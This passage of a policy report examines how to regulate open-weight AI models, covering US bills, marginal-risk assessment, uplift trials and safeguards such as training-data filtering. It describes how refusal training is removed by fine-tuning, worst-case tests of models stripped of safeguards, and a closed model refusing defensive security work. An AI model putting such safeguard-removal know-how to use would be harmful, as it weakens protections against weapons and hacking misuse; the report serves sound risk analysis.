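Deliberate misuse is harder to review for. Critics of reviewing open models argue that a safe result means little if criminals can then remove the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, so the possibility of removal is no reason to leave them out. The comparison is weak because the developer of a closed model can inspect a customer's fine-tuning data and close the account, and distillation produces a different and usually less capable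 model. A better answer is for reviewers to test an open-weight model with its refusal training removed, as a criminal would use it, and judge the release on that result.

A review of this kind needs consequences, and MacCarthy accepts that the government would have to ban models that failed it. Critics say bans are useless because copies spread around the world within minutes, but MacCarthy points out that most people get models through Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model from ordinary companies and careless users, but it would do much less to stop a hostile government or a well-funded criminal group, which could get a copy abroad and run it on its own machines. If the developer is American, the government can avoid most of this problem by deciding before the weights are public.

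A White House body called the SI Force has since set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. It is unclear how the deadline applies to open-weight developers. If it covers companies as a whole, Meta would need an auditor because of its closed Muse Wonder system, and the auditor could also examine how Meta decides to publish weights. If it excludes open models, as the August framework does, a company that publishes the weights of every model it builds might not need an auditor.

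Auditing a company suits open-weight development fairly well because the auditor can look at tests and decisions that come before publication. But an auditor who starts at the end of December is too late to influence the release of Muse Spark Open or Amazon's Ergo, which are both already public.

### Three proposals in Congress

Two days after Trump signed the order, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that on 23 July the group introduced the draft's frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors,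 has since published a revised version without her Republican co-lead, Jay Obernolte.

Two stronger proposals followed. Three members of the House, one of them a Republican, published the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, two weeks after an outline (Targeted News Service carried the announcement). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

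| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Is publishing weights a covered release? | Yes, explicitly in the July text | Probably, since approval comes before release | Probably, since testing comes before external deployment |
| Does the developer need approval? | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Yes | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |
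| Who does the testing or checking? | Licensed private organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the clearest about open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It also lists the release of weights among the changes to a model that can require a new risk assessment. A company that had offered a model through its own service and then decided to publish the weights would have to publish a new report covering the release.

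This rule is sensible because a risk assessment for a hosted service may assume that the developer can monitor and ban users. However, the developer could publish the new report at the same time as the weights, so nobody outside the company would have time to read it and object.

How much outside checking a developer faces would depend on its size. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. Only a very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions were adequate. In a release, Congressman Jay Obernolte's office defends this as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. These thresholds have the same drawback as SB 53's revenue test, because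 a smaller company can also publish a very capable model.

Even for the largest companies, the licensed organisation would assess the developer rather than each release, and would have to report at least every six months. In late 2026 the leading American open-weight model changed twice in less than seven weeks, so a company could easily publish weights between two reports. The organisation could report more often if it thought the risks required it, and one that took open weights seriously would report before each planned publication.

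Two of the bill's definitions would cause problems for open models. The first treats a model's help with a biological or cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that an existing open-weight model already makes the same help public. But the bill separately excludes information that people can find in a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from other AI models should not count as publicly available. The drafters would need to settle this, because under the developer's reading one careless release would lower the standard for every later developer.

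The second is the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, even if it harms nobody. That makes sense for a closed model, where such a change means someone has broken in. Meta's licences, however, let people modify its models if they follow the rules. If Meta learned that a user had fine-tuned a covered model to write malicious code, the change would arguably be unauthorised, and Meta would have 72 hours to report it. With thousands of modified versions in circulation, the regulator could receive a flood of reports about trivial licence breaches. Under a licence with no restrictions, such as MIT, the same modification would be authorised and nobody would have to report it.

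The MONITOR Act deals with the timing problem most directly. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which an advanced model needs approval before release. For an open-weight model, that is the last point at which a decision can still be effective. A mistaken refusal would also do more harm than it would for a closed model, whose developer could offer a restricted service while it argued with the regulator. There is no equally useful way to partly publish weights.

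The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. This would help with open weights because a developer may use a model privately for weeks before publishing it, and evaluators could start testing before the release was announced. The draft would also let officials demand meaningful human oversight of AI development and limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Its weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, routine testing might not begin until July 2028.

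### Halt orders after the weights are public

A halt order issued after publication could close download pages and hosted services, but private copies would keep working. A recall under the EU's AI Act would have the same limit.

Such an order would still make the model harder to find, slow the spread of modified versions and warn businesses not to build on it. Running the largest models takes expensive servers, so losing access to American cloud companies would be a real obstacle for many users.

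An order achieves much less after a model's weights are published, so the standard for issuing one should depend on the form of release. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, described its emergency authority as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That standard works for a closed model, which the developer can switch off once the danger becomes immediate. With open weights, officials may have to act while the danger is serious but still uncertain, because they will have no effective power left by the time it is immediate. A short pause for further tests would be a fairer response to uncertain evidence than a permanent ban, and it would delay the developer by only a few weeks.

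Drafters can easily assume that a release can end. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a developer to keep its audit reports for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years. For a hosted service, the five years start when the developer switches the service off. If the developer has published the weights, they might start when it removes its download page, or never, since other people can go on sharing the model indefinitely.

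### Proposals to promote American open models

Some members of Congress want to regulate advanced releases, while others want more of them. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This publicity may influence cautious businesses, but it gives developers no reason to test their models more carefully, and having an American developer does not make an open model less risky.

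The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that companies claiming protection from antitrust law should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The leading closed developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including foreign companies that distil their models. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a bill that he and three other members of Congress introduced in July would allow more sharing of information about such threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour.

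The proposal responds to a real weakness in the American supply of open models. Releases are voluntary and irregular, so a business that builds on one cannot know whether a successor will appear. Leading American companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Chinese models attract users mainly through low prices. Many hosts can offer the same published model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A regular supply of American weights would give those hosts an alternative.

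This arrangement is attractive for safety because the evaluation would come before publication and the company would gain something by agreeing to it. Under the August framework, by contrast, a developer reportedly avoids review by publishing its weights. But a fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators. If a company owed the public a model by June and the evaluators found a problem in May, the company, its customers and perhaps the government would all want them to pass it. The evaluators would need the authority to delay a release without putting the company's legal protection at risk.

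The commercial terms may be harder to agree on. Companies would receive help against distillation in exchange for publishing weights, which anyone can distill without an account. They might accept this for models a generation behind their best, from which rivals would learn less. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, so they would join only if cooperation on security were worth more than the sales they lost to free copies of their older products. A company that declined could continue as before, and Meta, Amazon and other developers that already publish weights could keep doing so without an evaluation unless they wanted the antitrust protection.

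## Whether a release adds risk beyond what is already available

Marginal risk is the expected harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on the concept when they decided to publish weights, and tests suggest that Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss and Inkling each added little risk. Marginal risk works well for judging a single release but badly for a long series of them, because many small additions can build up to a large one. It also doesn't address whether the benefits of a release are worth the harm.

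### Marginal risk, absolute risk and uplift

The definition is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 gangs a year attempt a bank fraud, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims €50,000. The expected harm is €5 million a year. A company then publishes a model that helps the gangs write better letters, and their success rate rises to 12%. The expected harm is now €6 million a year, so the marginal risk of the release is €1 million a year.

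Absolute risk is the full €6 million. Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's performance of a harmful task when they use a model, here the rise from 10% to 12%. Researchers can measure uplift in a trial, but marginal risk also depends on what happens outside it. If another 200 gangs take up this fraud because of the model, expected harm rises to €7.2 million and marginal risk to €2.2 million, although uplift is the same. If the banks then use the model to recognise such letters and cut the success rate to 8%, expected harm falls to €4.8 million and marginal risk becomes negative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which found a high-level consensus for judging openness by marginal risk, allowed that a release could raise or lower risk.

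How much risk a release adds depends largely on what it is compared with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit. The model came close to the leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2 therefore added little to what the best models could do, but a good deal to what a member of the public could get a model to do. The second comparison matters more for misuse, although determined people can sometimes get round a closed model's refusals.

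*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of a given kind of misuse and works through two cases.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Individual hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
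| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already produce such images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders search for flaws too, and pay outsiders who report them | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real incidents; fine-tuned models can depict a chosen person and need little skill |
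| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk | Fairly easily, since AI also helps defenders | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | Better safeguards in future models will not affect those already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, often because they described a danger without assessing how much of it already existed.

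Kapoor and colleagues' assessment of the risk from software flaws is now outdated. They assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. An open-weight model with that ability would need a fresh assessment. Their method is still sound, but they acknowledged that it covers only known kinds of misuse and offers no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or to account for what is lost when a model is not released.

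### Meta's trials of Llama 3.1 405B

Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta ran two uplift trials that compared people who had the model and the internet with people who had only the internet.

The first, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), concerned hacking. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour trying to break into a simulated system with a search engine but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on it.

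With Llama, the novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

The trial is weak evidence that the model gave no help. With 31 novices whose results varied widely, it could detect only a large effect. The 22% gain may have been a real effect of the model, but practice could also explain it, because everyone used Llama second. The trial may also have missed a benefit because some participants were short of time in the second hour and some let the model finish long answers for the sake of the observers. It does show that Llama 3.1 405B did not turn novices into competent hackers within an hour.

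Wan and colleagues also compared Llama with other models, which comes closer to measuring marginal risk. In simulated conversations meant to trick a victim into opening a malicious file, human graders gave Llama 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Llama outscored GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth at exploiting flaws in very small programs. In 85 runs where it had to carry out an attack by itself, every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the model for hacking or build more elaborate software around it, and they acknowledged that a skilled attacker who did might have more success.

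The second trial concerned chemical and biological weapons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no relevant training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used the internet, while the rest also had Llama models with web search, tools for running code and a library of several hundred scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. They found no significant uplift from Llama overall, for either kind of weapon or for either size of model tested, and Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk of aiding such attacks.

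This design was better than the hacking trial's because it had a separate control group. Meta says it calculated that the sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the trial could have missed. The result matched other assessments of the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and found that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with having internet access.

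### The disagreement over biology

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached the opposite view about the same model in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They discussed a difficult virology procedure with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three could guide a user through it accurately.

Brent and McKelvey argue that most safety assessments are mistaken about tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words. Written advice from a model is of limited use if weapons work needs a lot of tacit knowledge, but they think words can convey most of what matters. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011 without formal training. They also object that standard tests overlook how much a model might help people who already have some skill.

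The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Meta tested whether people with the model wrote better plans than people without it. Brent and McKelvey assessed whether the model's advice was correct, with no control group. Correct advice indicates absolute risk, but it adds to the danger only if the user could not have got it elsewhere and can act on it. Two of the three models Brent and McKelvey assessed were closed, and if those gave the same advice, Llama's release added less risk than its answers alone would suggest. It still added some, because Meta cannot correct or withdraw downloaded copies.

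*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can act on such advice in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

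Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

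Practical skill therefore seems to matter more than Brent and McKelvey allow, at least for beginners working alone. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to move your hands. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out a moderate uplift, and it did not test Brent and McKelvey's claim about people with existing skills. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so a developer who wanted to rely on its result for an open-weight model released in late 2026 would have to repeat it with that model.

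### Testing a model without its safeguards

Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so worst-case testing measures what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and tried to make it more dangerous. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests show only the minimum a model might do if misused, while simulated tampering gives a better estimate of the maximum. They consider such tests necessary before a developer releases weights.

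OpenAI ran a study of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, and who could train such a model further but not build one from scratch. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without weakening its other abilities. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and, separately, to solve hacking challenges.

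The study assessed the altered gpt-oss both in absolute terms and against what was already available. For the absolute assessment, OpenAI compared it with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 overall and on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, on which it scored a point higher. For the marginal assessment, OpenAI compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology, but mostly by a small margin. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability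 without substantially advancing what was available, and went ahead with the release.

OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same dangerous training, as Wallace and colleagues admit, so the comparison underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. The choice of o3 version could have the opposite effect. OpenAI tested a version that had no refusal training and was not available to the public, using it to represent the most that someone might get out of o3 by tricking it. If tricking the public version got them less than that, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests.

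A release can also add little risk when the absolute risk is high. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the best models on one of OpenAI's biology tests, both open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. gpt-oss added little on that test partly because other models already did so well. All the models were still far worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

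Thinking Machines took a similar approach with Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research checked whether the models would deceive or sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions were no more dangerous than open-weight models already available, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

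Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling had more outside involvement than OpenAI's, but it is harder to check because the company names no comparison models and gives no scores. It may also have understated the worst case, because the fine-tuning seems to have aimed at removing refusals, whereas OpenAI tried to make its model as capable as possible in dangerous fields. To its credit, Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

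### When small additions build up

Suppose that ten open-weight models appear one after another and each raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5%. Together they raise it by 63%:

1.05^10 = 1.63

Each developer compared its model with the best public one, found a small difference and released the model, which then became the baseline for the next developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risk can grow in this way even if each release looks acceptable. Published models stay in circulation, so only better defences can lower the baseline. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each of the ten releases, the risk would end up slightly below where it started.

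Releases planned at the same time create another difficulty. Suppose two companies each intend to publish a model next month, and either model alone would raise the risk by 20%, but the second would add nothing further. Each company can correctly argue that its own release makes no difference because the other is coming anyway. If both publish, the risk rises by 20% even though neither release has any marginal risk. Something like this may have happened in 2025. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's comparison for relying on a baseline that keeps changing, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

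Marginal risk is the right measure for a single company deciding whether to release a model. If nine similar models are public, withholding a tenth avoids only the risk that the tenth would have added. A regulator, however, makes a rule for all the companies it governs, so it should compare the risk if all of them publish with the risk if none do. It should include foreign releases that it cannot prevent in both cases.

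A cumulative review would deal with much of the problem. Regulators could take the risk at a fixed date as the baseline and decide in advance how large an increase to accept. With a limit of 30% and releases that each add 5%, the first five would bring the total to 28% and the sixth would exceed the limit. The sixth developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the first, but fishing quotas treat boats that arrive late the same way. Regulators could also respond by funding better defences. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the trend across releases should change the threshold for publishing. A public body would be better placed to do this, since each developer knows only its own unpublished results and has a commercial interest in the answer.

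Cumulative review would take a lot of work if every small model needed a full investigation. Tse and colleagues therefore propose to match the effort to a model's capability. A model that surpassed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One at the same level would go through standard tests, and one well below it would need only a simplified evaluation. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but the best closed models keep improving. A model "well below" them in 2028 could still be more dangerous than any that exists today, so the scheme also needs fixed danger levels. The framework has such levels, which it calls red lines.

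Most developers do far less than this. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Nobody can calculate the total risk added by successive releases if developers do not measure how much each one adds.

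### The July 2026 dispute over benefits and defence

Assessing a release means weighing its marginal risks against its marginal benefits. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July with more than 250 signatories, makes the industry's case for these benefits. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter appeared while American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

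The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They also argue that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and application makers, and give customers control, since customers can keep their data on their own machines and keep using a model even if its supplier withdraws it. They claim that openness helps security because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss.

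Several of these points have good independent support. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. They also say that open weights let people other than the developer decide how a model should behave. Tse and colleagues mention benefits for speakers of less common languages, whom large companies may neglect, and for places without reliable internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

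The benefits also have limits. According to Kapoor and colleagues, much research needs the training data as well as the weights, and open developers learn less than closed ones from their users' conversations. Cheaper models also don't change the fact that only a few companies make AI chips. Several signatories gain commercially from open weights, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, and the cloud companies that host them.

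Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Anthropic earns its money from closed models and so has the opposite interest. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He accepted that openness widens access, gives customers more control and strengthens competition, at least for some uses. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite was at least as likely.

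His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He therefore wants safety tests to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He also proposed measures on chips and distillation, which concern competition with China more than openness.

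The letter is more convincing on computer security than on biology. Hugging Face, for example, turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because Claude refused much of the work. Millions of organisations run software that needs protecting, and no closed developer could vet them all. But relatively few laboratories and companies develop vaccines against pandemics, so a closed developer could vet them and give them special access. Publishing the weights would add little to their work and give everyone else the same capability.

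The letter's comparison with open-source software is also incomplete, because honest users of a shared program want its corrections, while people who misuse a model have good reason to keep the old version.

Who benefits also depends on how quickly each group could get the same capability without the release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this. Well-equipped attackers, such as states and large criminal groups, can steal a model, distil one or find a foreign substitute. Ordinary defenders often cannot. If the chance of finding a substitute is constant over time, the capability that an immediate release adds to a group after t years is:

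added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 a year for well-equipped attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so without the release, attackers would wait about 13 months on average for a substitute and defenders about 17 months. After one year, a release adds 39% of the model's full usefulness for attackers and 50% for defenders, because more of the attackers would have found a substitute by then. On this comparison, withholding the model hurts defenders more.

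Small-time criminals, by contrast, have almost no other way to get such a model, so a release gives them nearly 100% of its usefulness. If the model were equally useful to all three groups, and each unit of capability did as much harm when used by either kind of attacker as it prevented when used by defenders, a release would cause more harm than it prevented. Defensive use would have to prevent about 2.8 times as much harm per unit to offset this (1.39 ÷ 0.50), before accounting for the fact that a release can't be reversed. These rates are illustrative, and Commey found that the best policy depended strongly on the range of values he allowed. The exercise still helps to separate two questions that people often conflate, because withholding a model may stop a great many ordinary criminals even if it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service.

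### What evidence can settle and what it cannot

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could establish. Others would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model help people carry out dangerous work? | Repeat trials like that of Hong and colleagues with new models and with skilled participants |
| Could they get the same help elsewhere? | Run the same tests on rival models, with equal effort to remove their safeguards |
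| Do attackers or defenders make faster use of it? | Record attacks and how quickly organisations repair known flaws |
| How much everyday benefit justifies a small chance of mass death? | A choice of values |
| Is a developer responsible for harm that a rival's release would have caused anyway? | A choice of values |
| Who has to prove their case when the evidence is missing? | A choice of values, though the cost of each kind of error is partly a matter of fact |

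Amodei wants tests before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, though tests could answer only part of that question. A test can show that a model finds flaws in hospital software, but not how many hospitals will install the repairs within a month. Officials need records from hospitals to learn that, and they could collect some of them while the model is available only as a hosted service.

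Even a good estimate of the added risk does not settle whether to release a model, because the risk must still be weighed against the benefits. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives one person's guess that releasing models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The post also argues that open weights could, all else equal, reduce the larger danger of AI systems escaping human control, by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. Someone who accepted the figure could still oppose such releases because the deaths would be fairly direct and the gains speculative, or support them because the larger danger threatens everyone.

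The letter and Amodei's reply differ most clearly on the burden of proof. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants the developer of any sufficiently capable model to test it first. Nobody can reverse an open-weight release, so waiting for demonstrated harm makes less sense for an open model than for a closed one. This is a reason to test models before release, at least those near the level at which they could help someone kill many people, but not a reason for a presumption against publishing the far larger number of models that are nowhere near that level.

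## Safeguards that stay in a model after release

Some safeguards run alongside a model, and whoever operates the model can switch them off. Others are part of the weights, so every copy includes them, but users can weaken them with further training. The most durable safeguard so far is leaving dangerous information out of the training data. In tests on small models, it lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Nobody has published evidence that it works as well in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and it offers little protection against hacking or fraud.

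### Safeguards around a model and inside it

Filters such as Llama Guard 3 are safeguards separate from the model, so users can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still considers them useful because they prevent accidents, stop unskilled users and give product builders a starting point.

Refusal training is a safeguard inside the model, but it leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and people with modest skills can cheaply remove the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally, so a firm that adapts Llama to answer insurance claims may make it less safe without noticing.

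Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside a model survives deliberate further training or editing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so researchers measure how much training a safeguard withstands, in tokens or in steps. In each step, the computer processes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

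If a model has never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject, which takes more work than removing a refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without.

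Their filter works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons.
2. A program searches all the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in, which was the case for about 92% of the documents in the main training stage.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 example documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain unwanted knowledge.
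4. The program removes documents that score above a set limit and puts the others back.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The compute it needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the share falls as models grow. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same filter would take about 0.014% of the training compute (0.83% × 6.9 ÷ 405).

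O'Brien and colleagues removed more documents than this design requires. For the main training stage of their two principal filtered models, they used the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents, many of them harmless. They used the classifier for only one of these models, in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. They first dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and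 reading comprehension.

They then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models still substantially resisted learning it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text did not give the filtered models the knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, the main alternative they tested, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text.

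Ten thousand steps of training took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power. Compiling the documents and questions for this harmless stand-in subject cost more than $200,000, and real weapons material would be harder to assemble. A state weapons programme could still do it, so filtering protects mainly against amateurs and small groups.

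The method failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences withstood further training when the abstract was also in the prompt.

This weakness matters more as models use search tools, but filtering still has some value. A person who can find the right paper already has the information, so the model adds less. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than novices, but that nobody has tested whether expertise helps large models search too. If so, a model without the background knowledge would be worse at finding and combining the right papers.

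O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false information about the subject, which worked no better than filtering alone. In some cases, the false documents even raised the filtered models' scores.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

Anthropic's results from the same month were weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model. Its score on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

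(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores on general knowledge, prose and computer code did not drop significantly. But two thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and even the unfiltered model had little of it. Chen and colleagues also did not establish how well the filtered model would resist further training.

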